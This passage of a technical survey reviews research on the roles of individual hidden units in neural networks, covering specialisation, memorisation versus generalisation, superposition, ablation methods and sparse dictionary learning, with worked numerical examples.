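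Example C also shows how units could compete. If unit 1 had an activation of 3 on C instead of 1, the output would be 4, the error would be zero, and unit 2 would learn nothing from C. An overfitted unit could slow a core unit's learning in this way. If one unit already uses the fence in the background to identify a photograph of a partridge, little error remains on that photograph to train a unit that responds to plumage. A core unit could also leave nothing for an overfitted unit to learn, and the equation does not determine which unit learns first.

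Davel and colleagues then looked at trained networks with up to ten hidden layers, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the first two layers, most units were active for some of the images in several classes. In deeper layers, a unit was active for nearly all the images in a class or for none of them. To test how well this on/off pattern predicts the class, they treated each unit as a classifier that estimates the class from whether the unit is active, and multiplied the estimates of all the units in a layer. In the later layers of sufficiently deep and wide networks, these combined estimates were about as accurate as the network itself. Sigmoidal units, whose S-shaped activation function levels off at both ends, gave similar results when they counted an activation above 0.5 as "on".

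A unit that is inactive for every image in a class can't affect the network's answer on those images, so it will usually count as confusing for that class. So deep layers should have many confusing units simply because their units specialise by class. Davel and colleagues did not directly link their findings to generalisation.

Theunissen (2021), in *Generalization in deep learning*, applies the idea to noisy training data. He argues that networks can fit a great deal of noise and still generalise because different units deal with different parts of the training set. If so, the kind of noise should affect the mix of roles. Heavy noise in a picture of a frog may activate units that ordinary frog pictures do not, and those units could become purely overfitted. A mislabelled picture, however, activates the same units at the start of training as it would with the right label, because the picture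 itself is unchanged. Those units must then learn from both clean and mislabelled frogs, which would make mixed units more likely than separate ones, at least in the early layers.

### Teacher and student networks

Theorists have studied specialisation in a setting where they know what each unit ought to learn. A small network with fixed weights, the teacher, computes the right answers for random inputs. A second network, the student, trains on those answers. The overlap between student unit *i* and teacher unit *n* measures how similar their weights are:

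*R*<sub>*in*</sub> = (**w**<sub>*i*</sub> · **w**<sub>*n*</sub>\*) / *N*

where **w**<sub>*i*</sub> and **w**<sub>*n*</sub>\* are the incoming weights of the two units and *N* is the number of inputs. Suppose there are four inputs and the teacher has two units, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). A student unit with weights (1, 1, 1, −1) has an overlap of 0.5 with each of them, so it is not specialised. If its last weight changes to 1, the overlaps become 1 and 0, and the unit does the job of the first teacher unit alone.

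Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, describe how units come to play different roles in sigmoidal networks whose outgoing weights are fixed. For a long time, all the student units have about the same overlap with all the teacher units, and the error on new inputs barely falls. Then each student unit comes to match one teacher unit, and the error drops sharply.

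The type of unit affects whether this transition is abrupt or gradual. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, calculated how specialisation depends on the amount of training data when student and teacher have the same number of units. With three or more sigmoidal units, the favoured state of the network changes abruptly from unspecialised to specialised at a critical amount of data, and the error drops abruptly too. A state that generalises badly remains stable however much data there is, so training can get stuck in it. With ReLU units, specialisation also begins at a critical amount of data, but it grows gradually from zero.

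ReLU networks also have two competing states, but both generalise well. In one, each student unit matches a teacher unit. In the other, each student unit has weights that point away from those of its teacher unit, and the remaining units make up the difference. This is possible because

max(*x*, 0) = max(−*x*, 0) + *x*

For *x* = 2 the right-hand side is 0 + 2 = 2, and for *x* = −3 it is 3 − 3 = 0. One unit supplies the first term, and many weakly aligned units together supply approximately the second. In very large networks the two states have exactly the same error. Two networks can therefore generalise equally well even when their units play quite different roles, so test accuracy does not necessarily determine the mix of roles.

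Oostwal and colleagues confirmed the general pattern by simulating small networks with four hidden units. However, their calculation uses a simplified form of training in which the training and test errors are effectively the same. It can explain how units specialise, but overfitted units cannot arise in it.

### Surplus units and noisy labels

Goldt and colleagues come closer to the question of overfitting, because they gave the student more units than the teacher and added random noise to the teacher's answers. When only the incoming weights of sigmoidal units could change, the surplus units had nothing to match and picked up the noise instead. For a small learning rate, the final error on new inputs is approximately

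(σ²η / 2π) · (*L* + *M*/√3)

where σ is the size of the noise, *M* is the number of teacher units and *L* is the number of surplus units. With a two-unit teacher, a student with five units ends up with about 3.6 times the error of a student with two. Each surplus unit adds more error than a unit that has a teacher unit to match.

Surplus units resemble overfitted units, but they don't meet the definition. The student sees each example only once, so there is no fixed training set on which these units could help.

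The result is very different when the outgoing weights are also trained. In one run with five student units and two teacher units, two student units matched the first teacher unit and three matched the second, leaving none that responded only to noise. The outgoing weights of each group added up to roughly the outgoing weight of the teacher unit it matched. The student was in effect averaging several noisy estimates of each teacher unit, so larger students made smaller errors.

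ReLU students with extra units did not divide up the teacher's units as neatly. The extra units increased error when only the incoming weights were trained, but made no difference when both layers were. Whether extra units increase error therefore depends on the activation function and on which weights are trained, as well as on the number of units.

### Winner-take-most

In the teacher–student setting, researchers fix in advance what the units should learn. Real classes contain natural, unlabelled subgroups, such as partridges in snow and partridges in grass. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, found that hidden units can come to favour some of these subgroups over others, and Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, developed the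 finding further.

Each example in the artificial data is a list of 500 numbers, made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every number in one of 30 hidden patterns. Each pattern has a 1 in five positions of its own and a 0 everywhere else, and each of the two classes has 15 patterns. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, and its training labels give only the class, not the pattern.

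Each influential hidden unit nevertheless began to separate the patterns within one class. During training, the patterns that activated it most activated it more, and those that activated it least activated it less. The researchers call this winner-take-most. Some units ended up separating patterns of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes.

This helps because a unit that detects a single pattern picks up less noise. A classifier could add up the 75 numbers where the patterns of one class lie and subtract the 75 for the other class. The signal would be 5 or −5, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.4 × √150 ≈ 4.9, so the classifier would be right only about 85% of the time. A unit that detects a single pattern adds up just five numbers. Its signal is still 5, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.4 × √5 ≈ 0.9. Carbonnelle's network, which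 had learned to tell the patterns apart, classified 96.1% of new examples correctly.

### What winner-take-most needs

Peiffer and colleagues identify three necessary conditions: a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, more than one hidden unit, and enough noise in the training data. When they removed any one of these, the units separated only the two classes. In Carbonnelle's version of the experiment, test accuracy then fell to between 80% and 84%.

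That fall is weaker evidence for the benefits of winner-take-most than it seems. Without ReLU, or with a single hidden unit, the network can draw only one straight boundary between the classes. The adding-up classifier has the same limitation, and its 85% is about the best such a network could do. These two tests show that the network needs the capacity to tell patterns apart, but not that this process is the only way to use it. The third test is more informative because the network keeps its full capacity. With training noise of 0.1, adding up whole classes already gives the right answer for almost every training example, so little error is left to push the units towards single patterns.

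In the proposed mechanism, noise makes some examples difficult by making them more similar to the other class. Once the network classifies the easy examples correctly, the difficult ones account for most of the remaining loss and push whole patterns in the wrong direction. If a pattern often activates a unit, many of its examples still contribute to the unit's gradient and can counter this push. A pattern that seldom activates the unit has too few examples to do so, and it activates the unit even less often as training continues. The random starting weights determine which patterns keep activating which units. A pattern that stops activating one unit has to keep activating another, so a single hidden unit is not enough.

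Peiffer and colleagues also compared a network that generalised with one that memorised. Both had the same design and fitted all their training examples, but the noise in the training data was 0.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second. On new examples, the most influential unit in each network treated the patterns in a clearly different way. This comparison is more an illustration than a measurement, since it follows only one unit per network.

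Carbonnelle's experiments with other training settings give broader support:

| Network and training | Test accuracy | Separation of patterns within a class |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 15,000 examples | 96.1% | strong |
| One hidden layer, 1,500 examples | 81.0% | weaker |
| The same, with dropout on the inputs | 88.6% | stronger again |
| The same, after training on the same patterns with different classes | 88.1% | stronger again |
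| Five hidden layers, 15,000 examples | 97.7% | present in most layers |
| The same, with a learning rate 27 times lower | 84.1% | absent in the first layers |

Better separation went with better accuracy each time, although Carbonnelle judged the separation by eye. He found a similar effect in real images when he trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 with labels only for broad groups of classes. One unit came to distinguish rockets from everything else in their group. Among many networks trained with different settings, those that separated such subclasses more clearly also tended to generalise better.

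### Sparse and dense groups in delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training set early but begin to generalise only much later, which is called grokking. Grokking is useful for studying the roles of units because training accuracy is about 100% both before and after the network begins to generalise. A closer fit to the training data therefore cannot explain any difference between the units at these two stages, although it might explain such differences in Zhao and Zhang's 200-class experiment.

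Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied this in networks with one layer of 1,000 ReLU units. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer was always the product of the numbers in the same three positions. The network had to learn from 1,000 training examples which three positions mattered.

The researchers looked for the units that determined the network's output by removing units in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, and keeping the smallest group that still made the same predictions as the whole network. This group was large while the network fitted only its training set. When test accuracy jumped to 100%, the group shrank to six units in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

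Merrill and colleagues traced these few units back through training. Their weights were on average no larger than those of other units until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while the other units' weights slowly shrank under weight decay. The small group also began to reproduce the whole network's predictions on new inputs by itself, and the other units became worse at doing so. The units that had dominated earlier were mostly outside this group, and they died out.

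The experiment shows that the small group takes over just as the network starts to generalise. Its agreement with the network at the end of training is expected, because the researchers selected the group for controlling the finished network.

The size of the group may indicate what it computes. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, and a network can solve the task with one unit for each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six units. They did not show that the trained units work in either of these ways, though the groups of six and eight match the solutions in size. A four-unit solution also exists, but training never seemed to produce it.

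In terms of the four roles, the dense group looks overfitted and the sparse group looks like a core. Merrill and colleagues caution that the network "is not exactly memorizing" before the jump. Their evidence comes from a transformer that learned addition and, before it generalised fully, could already solve new sums that reversed the order of training sums, such as 5 + 3 after training on 3 + 5. This shows that an early solution can capture part of a rule, but not that the dense group in the 1,000-unit network did so.

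They describe the change as competition between the two groups. One group's growth and the other's decline fit that description, but they would also fit two separate processes, in which useful units grow and weight decay shrinks the rest. To tell these apart, researchers could remove the dense group's units shortly before the jump. If the dense group was holding the sparse one back, the network should then generalise sooner than it would after removing the same number of random units from outside the sparse group.

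### Where the predictions differ

Only Zhao and Zhang's account sorts units into the four roles, so the predictions below for the other four accounts are inferences.

| Account | A network that generalises well | A network that generalises badly |
|---|---|---|
| Competition conjecture | strong core units, few overfitted ones | many overfitted units, weak core units |
| Units as local classifiers | units whose active examples share a real pattern | units whose active examples have little in common |
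| Teacher and student | one or more core units for each teacher unit | unspecialised units, or surplus units that respond to noise |
| Winner-take-most | many units, each useful for a few patterns | units that do not separate the patterns within a class |
| Sparse and dense groups | a few core units, with the rest nearly inactive | many overfitted units, with the future core still weak |

The accounts differ most clearly on wide networks. When both layers of a sigmoidal student train, extra units share the computation of existing ones, so a wider network should have more core units. In delayed generalisation, nearly all the extra units stop contributing, so the core should stay small. These outcomes correspond to the redundant and prunable units of Casper and colleagues. They found that the random starting weights influence which kind a wide network develops, so both accounts could be right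 for different networks.

The competition conjecture implies that overfitted units remain an obstacle when training continues after a network has fitted its training set, because they leave little error for core units to learn from. Merrill and colleagues' results suggest instead that core units can still become dominant if weight decay keeps shrinking the others. Sorting the units of an image network into roles at regular intervals during this continued training would show whether its overfitted units persist.

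Testing the conjecture directly would require intervening in training. Researchers could remove the overfitted units halfway through and continue training, while removing the same number of randomly chosen non-core units from an identical copy of the network. If the conjecture is right, the core units of the first network should improve more on new images. Training that forces memorisation into chosen units is similar, but it assigns those units from the start, so it does not show whether overfitted units that arise by themselves limit the improvement of other units. The opposite result is also possible, because removing overfitted units brings back the error on the images they had fitted, and the remaining units might simply memorise those images.

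## How far can a single unit explain what a network does?

In some image networks, single units respond to recognisable things such as snow or aeroplanes, and removing a few of these units stops the network from recognising scenes in which those things matter. But recognising a single class usually depends on a group of units, and a unit may represent parts of several unrelated features. A unit's apparent importance also depends on how researchers remove it and whether they then retrain the network.

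### Matching units to visual concepts

The best case for meaningful units comes from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Bau and colleagues studied a VGG16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and looked for what each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer detects. For each unit, they took the strongest 1% of its activations over all positions in all images, and treated those positions as the area the unit marks. A second network, which labels every pixel of a photograph, marked the areas that show each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The match between a unit and a concept is

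IoU = (positions that both mark) / (positions that at least one of them marks)

where IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose there are 10,000 positions. If the unit marks 100 of them, aeroplanes cover 50, and 30 positions are in both areas, the IoU is 30 / (100 + 50 − 30) = 0.25.

Each unit's label was the concept it matched best, provided the IoU was at least 4%. Together, the units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

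The 1% rule limits the score for common concepts, so a threshold of 4% is stricter than it seems. If sky covered 20% of all positions, even a perfect sky detector could score at most 0.01 / 0.20 = 5%. The pixel labels are also unreliable, since the network that produced them had an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects. A unit's name is therefore a hypothesis that needs a separate check.

Bau and colleagues tested a unit that matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, using photographs from ImageNet, a dataset the network had not trained on. A threshold on this one unit's highest activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. The network's training labels included airfields and hangars but not aeroplanes, so the unit had learned to detect aeroplanes without a label for them.

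### A few units carry much of one class

To test whether the network uses these detectors, the researchers ranked the units on training images by their importance for recognising ski resorts. They then removed groups of units and measured balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) on held-out images.

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| none | 81.4% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% |
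| the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| all except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, but lowered its accuracy over all 365 scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. On average across classes, removing a class's top 20 units reduced balanced accuracy for that class to 53.0%, where chance is 50%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points.

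The network thus needs these units to recognise their class, and within this layer they are nearly sufficient for it. They matter for new images as well as training images, as one would expect of core units. But about twenty of them are needed to account for one class, and the network still does clearly better than chance without the top four.

Bau and colleagues obtained similar results with generators, networks that produce images. Removing 20 tree units from a generator of church scenes reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also help draw trees. In a generator of kitchens, the activation of one unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but some pictures had windows even when the unit was inactive.

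### Superposition

A network may represent far more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a beak) than it has units. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, so features share units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe an arrangement in which two units store three features. Let the features be a beak, plumage and a scratch on one training photograph. The two units have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. Each feature that is present adds its own pair of numbers to the two activations:

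- beak: (1, 0)
- plumage: (−0.5, 0.87)
- scratch: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Beak reading | Plumage reading | Scratch reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| plumage | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| scratch | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
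| beak and plumage | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, the next layer recovers it exactly, because the ReLU sets the negative values for the other two to zero. If two are present, their values are weaker, and if all three are present, the result is the same as if none were.

Setting unit 2 to zero leaves the beak reading unchanged. But a photograph with only plumage and one with only the scratch now each produce readings of 0.25 for both features, so the network can no longer tell them apart. Unit 2 helps the network represent both a real feature of birds and a memorised detail, so neither "core" nor "overfitted" fully describes it. The network stores the scratch across more than one unit.

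Superposition helps a network only if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, and at 90% they stored all five.

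These were tiny networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Later evidence suggests that the results do apply to language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that large language models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with a toy model's predictions.

One reason some units match single features is that a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives a network some incentive to align features with units. Elhage and colleagues note that some units in the models they had studied match features cleanly, but that such units seem rare in large language models. The finding about the aeroplane unit may therefore apply more to image networks than to language models.

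### Units that mix several kinds of information

Units can also respond to several features without superposition. Suppose one unit's activation is the sum of two features and another's is their difference. Both units respond to both features, but the next layer can recover each feature exactly by adding or subtracting the two activations. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlap between the directions that represent features, not by how many features each unit responds to. A direction is a pattern of activation across units, such as the pair of numbers for plumage above.

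*Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) shows how thoroughly units can mix information. The study examined the 512 units in the top layer of a network trained to identify people. Using photographs of 3,531 people, it measured how much of each unit's variation comes from identity, gender and the angle of the face.

| Property | Average share of a unit's variation | Performance with all 512 units |
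|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | nearly perfect |
| Gender | 0.45% | 91.1% correct |
| Viewing angle | 0.20% | average error of 7.35 degrees |

A single unit carries almost no information about gender or viewing angle, but the layer as a whole represents both well. A researcher who recorded units one at a time could easily conclude that the network had discarded this information.

Information about identity is spread so widely that a few randomly chosen units can distinguish people fairly well. Parde and colleagues measured the probability that the network represents two photographs of the same person more similarly than two photographs of different people. The probability was 0.95 with 16 random units, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two, where chance is 0.5. The units were only weakly correlated, with 95% of the correlations between pairs below 0.17 in size. Removing any one unit would therefore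 do little damage, even though every unit carries a good deal of information about identity.

Identity, gender and viewing angle were much easier to separate as directions, which are weighted combinations of units, than as individual units. Parde and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the layer and ranked the resulting directions by how much variation each one explained. Identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 directions, gender mostly in the next 50, and viewing angle in those after that. Each unit contributed about equally to all three groups, so the study shows that features share units. It does not show that the network stores more features than it has units, because principal component analysis cannot find more directions than there are units.

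Single units in a face network can still be useful to study. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) found in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* that the units most selective for particular people also helped to distinguish new faces and were important for recognition. So a unit can contribute to generalisation even if it has no simple meaning.

### The replacement value

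When a unit is removed, the value that replaces its activation can itself disrupt the network. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the network was using, from spoofing, in which the new value gives the rest of the network false information or puts it in a state that never occurred in training.

Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for half of the pictures and 6 for the other half, and the next layer subtracts 5, which leaves −1 or 1. If we replace the activation with its average of 5, the result is always 0 and the squared error is 1. If we replace it with zero, the result is always −5 and the average squared error is (16 + 36) / 2 = 26. Both replacements delete all of the unit's information about the picture, so the extra 25 comes from spoofing.

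Researchers commonly use one of three replacements: zero, the average activation, or the activation from a randomly chosen other input. Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average loss when the component's output is fixed at *a*

They measure the loss against the complete network's own predictions, and search for *a*\* by gradient descent, starting from the average. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than *a*\*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and cannot do better on average than the best constant in it. Any additional damage from another such replacement must therefore be spoofing.

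Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences in which it has to work out which of two people receives something. For the typical component, the effect of optimal ablation was:

- 11.1% of the effect of setting the component to zero
- 17.7% of the effect of using its output from another input
- 33.0% of the effect of setting it to its average

The components were attention heads and whole fully connected blocks, which are much larger than single units, so the percentages for units may differ.

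The choice of replacement value also changed which components seemed most important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful test, which replaces a component's output with the one it gives when the names in the sentence are changed. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

In the convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, setting a unit's activation to zero did less damage than setting it to its average. This could be because a ReLU unit that detects something rare outputs zero for most images, so the rest of the network receives zero from it more often than the average. The best replacement value depends on the network, so researchers cannot assume that zero will do more or less damage than the average.

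This matters for the four roles because Zhao and Zhang start with an entire layer set to zero, an input that the later layers never received in training. The first units restored may lower the loss partly by making the layer's activations more normal. Repeating the sorting with average or optimal values instead of zeros would show how many units change role.

### Recovery after retraining

A unit can be essential to a trained network but replaceable if training continues. In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) used a VGG16 trained to recognise 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. They defined the face units as the 20% of units in the last convolutional layer whose removal most harmed face recognition, and defined the object units the same way.

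Turning off the face units lowered the network's accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. Whenever retraining included faces, that accuracy returned to at least its original level, even if the face units stayed off throughout. The network also recovered fully after retraining with both the face units and the object units permanently off.

When the removed units were free to change again during retraining, they often resumed their earlier roles. Removing the original object units after retraining impaired object recognition about as much as it had before. The network reused its face units more when it relearned both faces and objects than when it relearned only faces.

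When the face units stayed off, the object units do not seem to have taken over their function, and Miao and Dobs did not identify which units did. The remaining units in the same layer may have changed, or earlier layers may have, since the removal affected only one layer.

Accuracy collapsed before it recovered through retraining, so the face units were not redundant. The network had no adequate substitute for them until it learned one. The original network therefore relied on those particular units, but a VGG16 can learn to recognise faces without them.

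### A stable ranking can be wrong

The top of Zhao and Zhang's feature-entropy ranking hardly changed between samples of images, but a score can repeatedly pick out the wrong units.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found a clear case of this in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. They scored the model's rows, the sets of weights that each produce one output number of a layer. To test stability, they compared the rankings from eight and 128 text samples. To test validity, they removed the 30% of rows that each score ranked as least important and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. If a score is valid, the model can do without the removed rows, so perplexity should stay low.

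| Score | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (size of weights times size of inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most stable scores were by far the worst at identifying which parts the model could do without. The other two, which trace the model's output back to the parts that contributed to it, were less stable but much better at this. The same pattern held in another model, Qwen3-8B.

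Average activation is very similar to the L1 norm, which the retrieval-of-function test uses to rank units. However, Eswar and colleagues ranked rows from all layers together, so differences in scale between layers could have distorted the ranking, a problem the retrieval-of-function test avoids. Their result is still a reason to test each ranking by removal rather than rely on its stability.

### Dictionaries of features

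If features share units, researchers can try to recover the features themselves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review the most popular method, sparse dictionary learning. It describes a layer's activations **h** as a sum of learned directions:

**h** ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*k*</sub>**d**<sub>*k*</sub>

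Each **d** is a direction, and each *a* is how strongly that direction is present. The dictionary can contain many more directions than the layer has units, but only a few of the *a* values should be above zero for any one input. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network with one wide hidden layer, learns the directions as it is trained to reproduce **h** under this restriction. In the two-unit example, a successful dictionary would contain three directions, one each for the beak, the plumage and the scratch.

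Sharkey and colleagues list several weaknesses:

- **Missing information:** When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computation.
- **Cost:** A dictionary often has more weights than the layer it describes, and each layer needs its own.
- **Misleading sparsity:** A direction for words that begin with "e" may fail to respond to "elephant", because a separate direction for elephants already covers that word.
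- **Dependence on data:** Dictionaries trained on general text had no good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats did.
- **No mechanism:** The directions describe activations, not how the network's weights compute them.

A dictionary can also score well without finding the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in a layer of 100 dimensions. Two common kinds of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but came close to only three of the true directions. In tests on real language models, dictionaries whose directions stayed random or nearly random scored almost as well as fully trained ones on some standard measures. For example, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well people or programs can describe the features. Trained dictionaries did much better on a more demanding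 test of control over a model's behaviour, so they do learn something useful.

### Memorised examples as features

Examining directions can reveal a difference between memorisation and generalisation that isn't visible in individual units. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy networks to compress inputs into two numbers and reconstruct them. The inputs had 10,000 possible features, each absent 99.9% of the time.

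With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction. The examples formed a regular polygon, while the directions of the features appeared to have no pattern. With many examples, the network stored five of the features in a pentagon and barely represented the rest. In between, the arrangement was disorderly, and adding training examples first raised the loss on new inputs, then lowered it.

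Both kinds of network had two hidden units, and both units helped store examples in the first kind of network and features in the second. Sorting the units by role would miss the important change, which is what the directions represent.

In a comment published with the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn replicated the general pattern, although his networks needed about 20,000 examples to reach the final stage, compared with 5,000 in the original. He found that networks began to store general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example alongside four general features, in place of a fifth. A memorised example can therefore displace a general feature within the same units.

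Henighan and colleagues call their theory of overfitting naive and leave open whether it applies to real networks. Researchers could test it on an image classifier by learning a dictionary of directions for one layer, removing the directions one at a time and measuring accuracy on the training and test sets. The four roles would then apply to directions instead of units.

Such a test would have to allow for overfitting by the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an ideal dictionary must meet. Real sparse autoencoders met these conditions on their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them as the test data differed more from it. If a direction behaves differently on an image classifier's training and test images, the cause could therefore be either the classifier or the dictionary. Training the dictionary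 on a mixture of both kinds of image, then testing it on other images of each kind, would help show which.

### Interactions between parts of the input

Another approach looks at which parts of an input work together, instead of looking inside the network. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) divide an input into parts, such as image patches or words, then hide different combinations of parts and record the network's confidence in the right answer.

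An AND interaction is an effect that occurs only when all the parts in a set are visible. If we consider only AND interactions, the effect of a set *T* is

*I*(*T*) = Σ<sub>*L*⊆*T*</sub> (−1)<sup>|*T*|−|*L*|</sup> *v*(*L*)

where *v*(*L*) is the network's confidence score when only the parts in *L* are visible. Suppose the score for "partridge" is 0 with everything hidden, 1 with only the beak visible, 2 with only the plumage and 5 with both. The interaction between beak and plumage is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2, which is the part of the score that neither patch produces alone. The full method also includes OR interactions, which occur when at least one part in the set is visible. Together, the interactions reproduce the network's score for every combination of hidden parts.

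To measure how well interactions carry over to new examples, the researchers average each one over the training set and over the test set, then compute

similarity = (sum of the smaller values) / (sum of the larger values)

If two interactions have average strengths of 2 and 1 on the training set but 2 and 0 on the test set, the similarity is (2 + 0) / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67. The calculation treats positive and negative effects separately.

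In three image classifiers and a small language model, similarity fell as the number of parts in an interaction rose, so only simple interactions carried over well. Three image networks followed through training relied mainly on simple interactions while training and test loss fell together. Once the gap between the two losses began to widen, complex interactions appeared, and many of them cancelled each other out. They appeared on only some of the training examples, so the method can identify the examples that a network has overfitted.

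The weights in a network's early layers mostly determined which examples it overfitted. Two networks with different early layers overfitted entirely different examples, even when they had the same design and training data and similar accuracy. This is further evidence against the idea that memorisation happens only in the last layers.

The method also has weaknesses. An input with *n* parts has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of visible and hidden parts, so ten parts require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million. Hiding a part means replacing it with a baseline value, usually an average, which can introduce the same kind of false information as replacing a unit's activation. The similarity measure uses test data, so it cannot independently explain poor test performance, although measuring the complexity of interactions requires only training data. The main weakness is that interactions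 describe what the network responds to without showing where or how it computes the response.

### What a unit's role still tells us

Units have one advantage over dictionary directions and interactions because they are actual parts of the network. Researchers can find them without fitting a second model, and can remove them and observe the result.

A role assigned by ablation applies only to one trained network, with a given replacement value and certain other units already restored. If a unit is labelled "overfitted" for partridges, the label alone does not show whether the unit stores a memorised detail or carries part of a real feature that happens to interfere with another on the test pictures.

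Confidence in a unit's role should grow if the role correctly predicts something that was not used to assign it. Bau and colleagues give an example using adversarial attacks, tiny changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. One attack made their network label a ski resort as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active, although the picture showed no beds, heads or sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones that ablation had already identified as important for the original class or the false one.

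A similar test is possible for overfitted units. If they store details of the training images, they should be unusually active when the network misclassifies new images that share those details, such as a photograph of another bird in front of the same fence.
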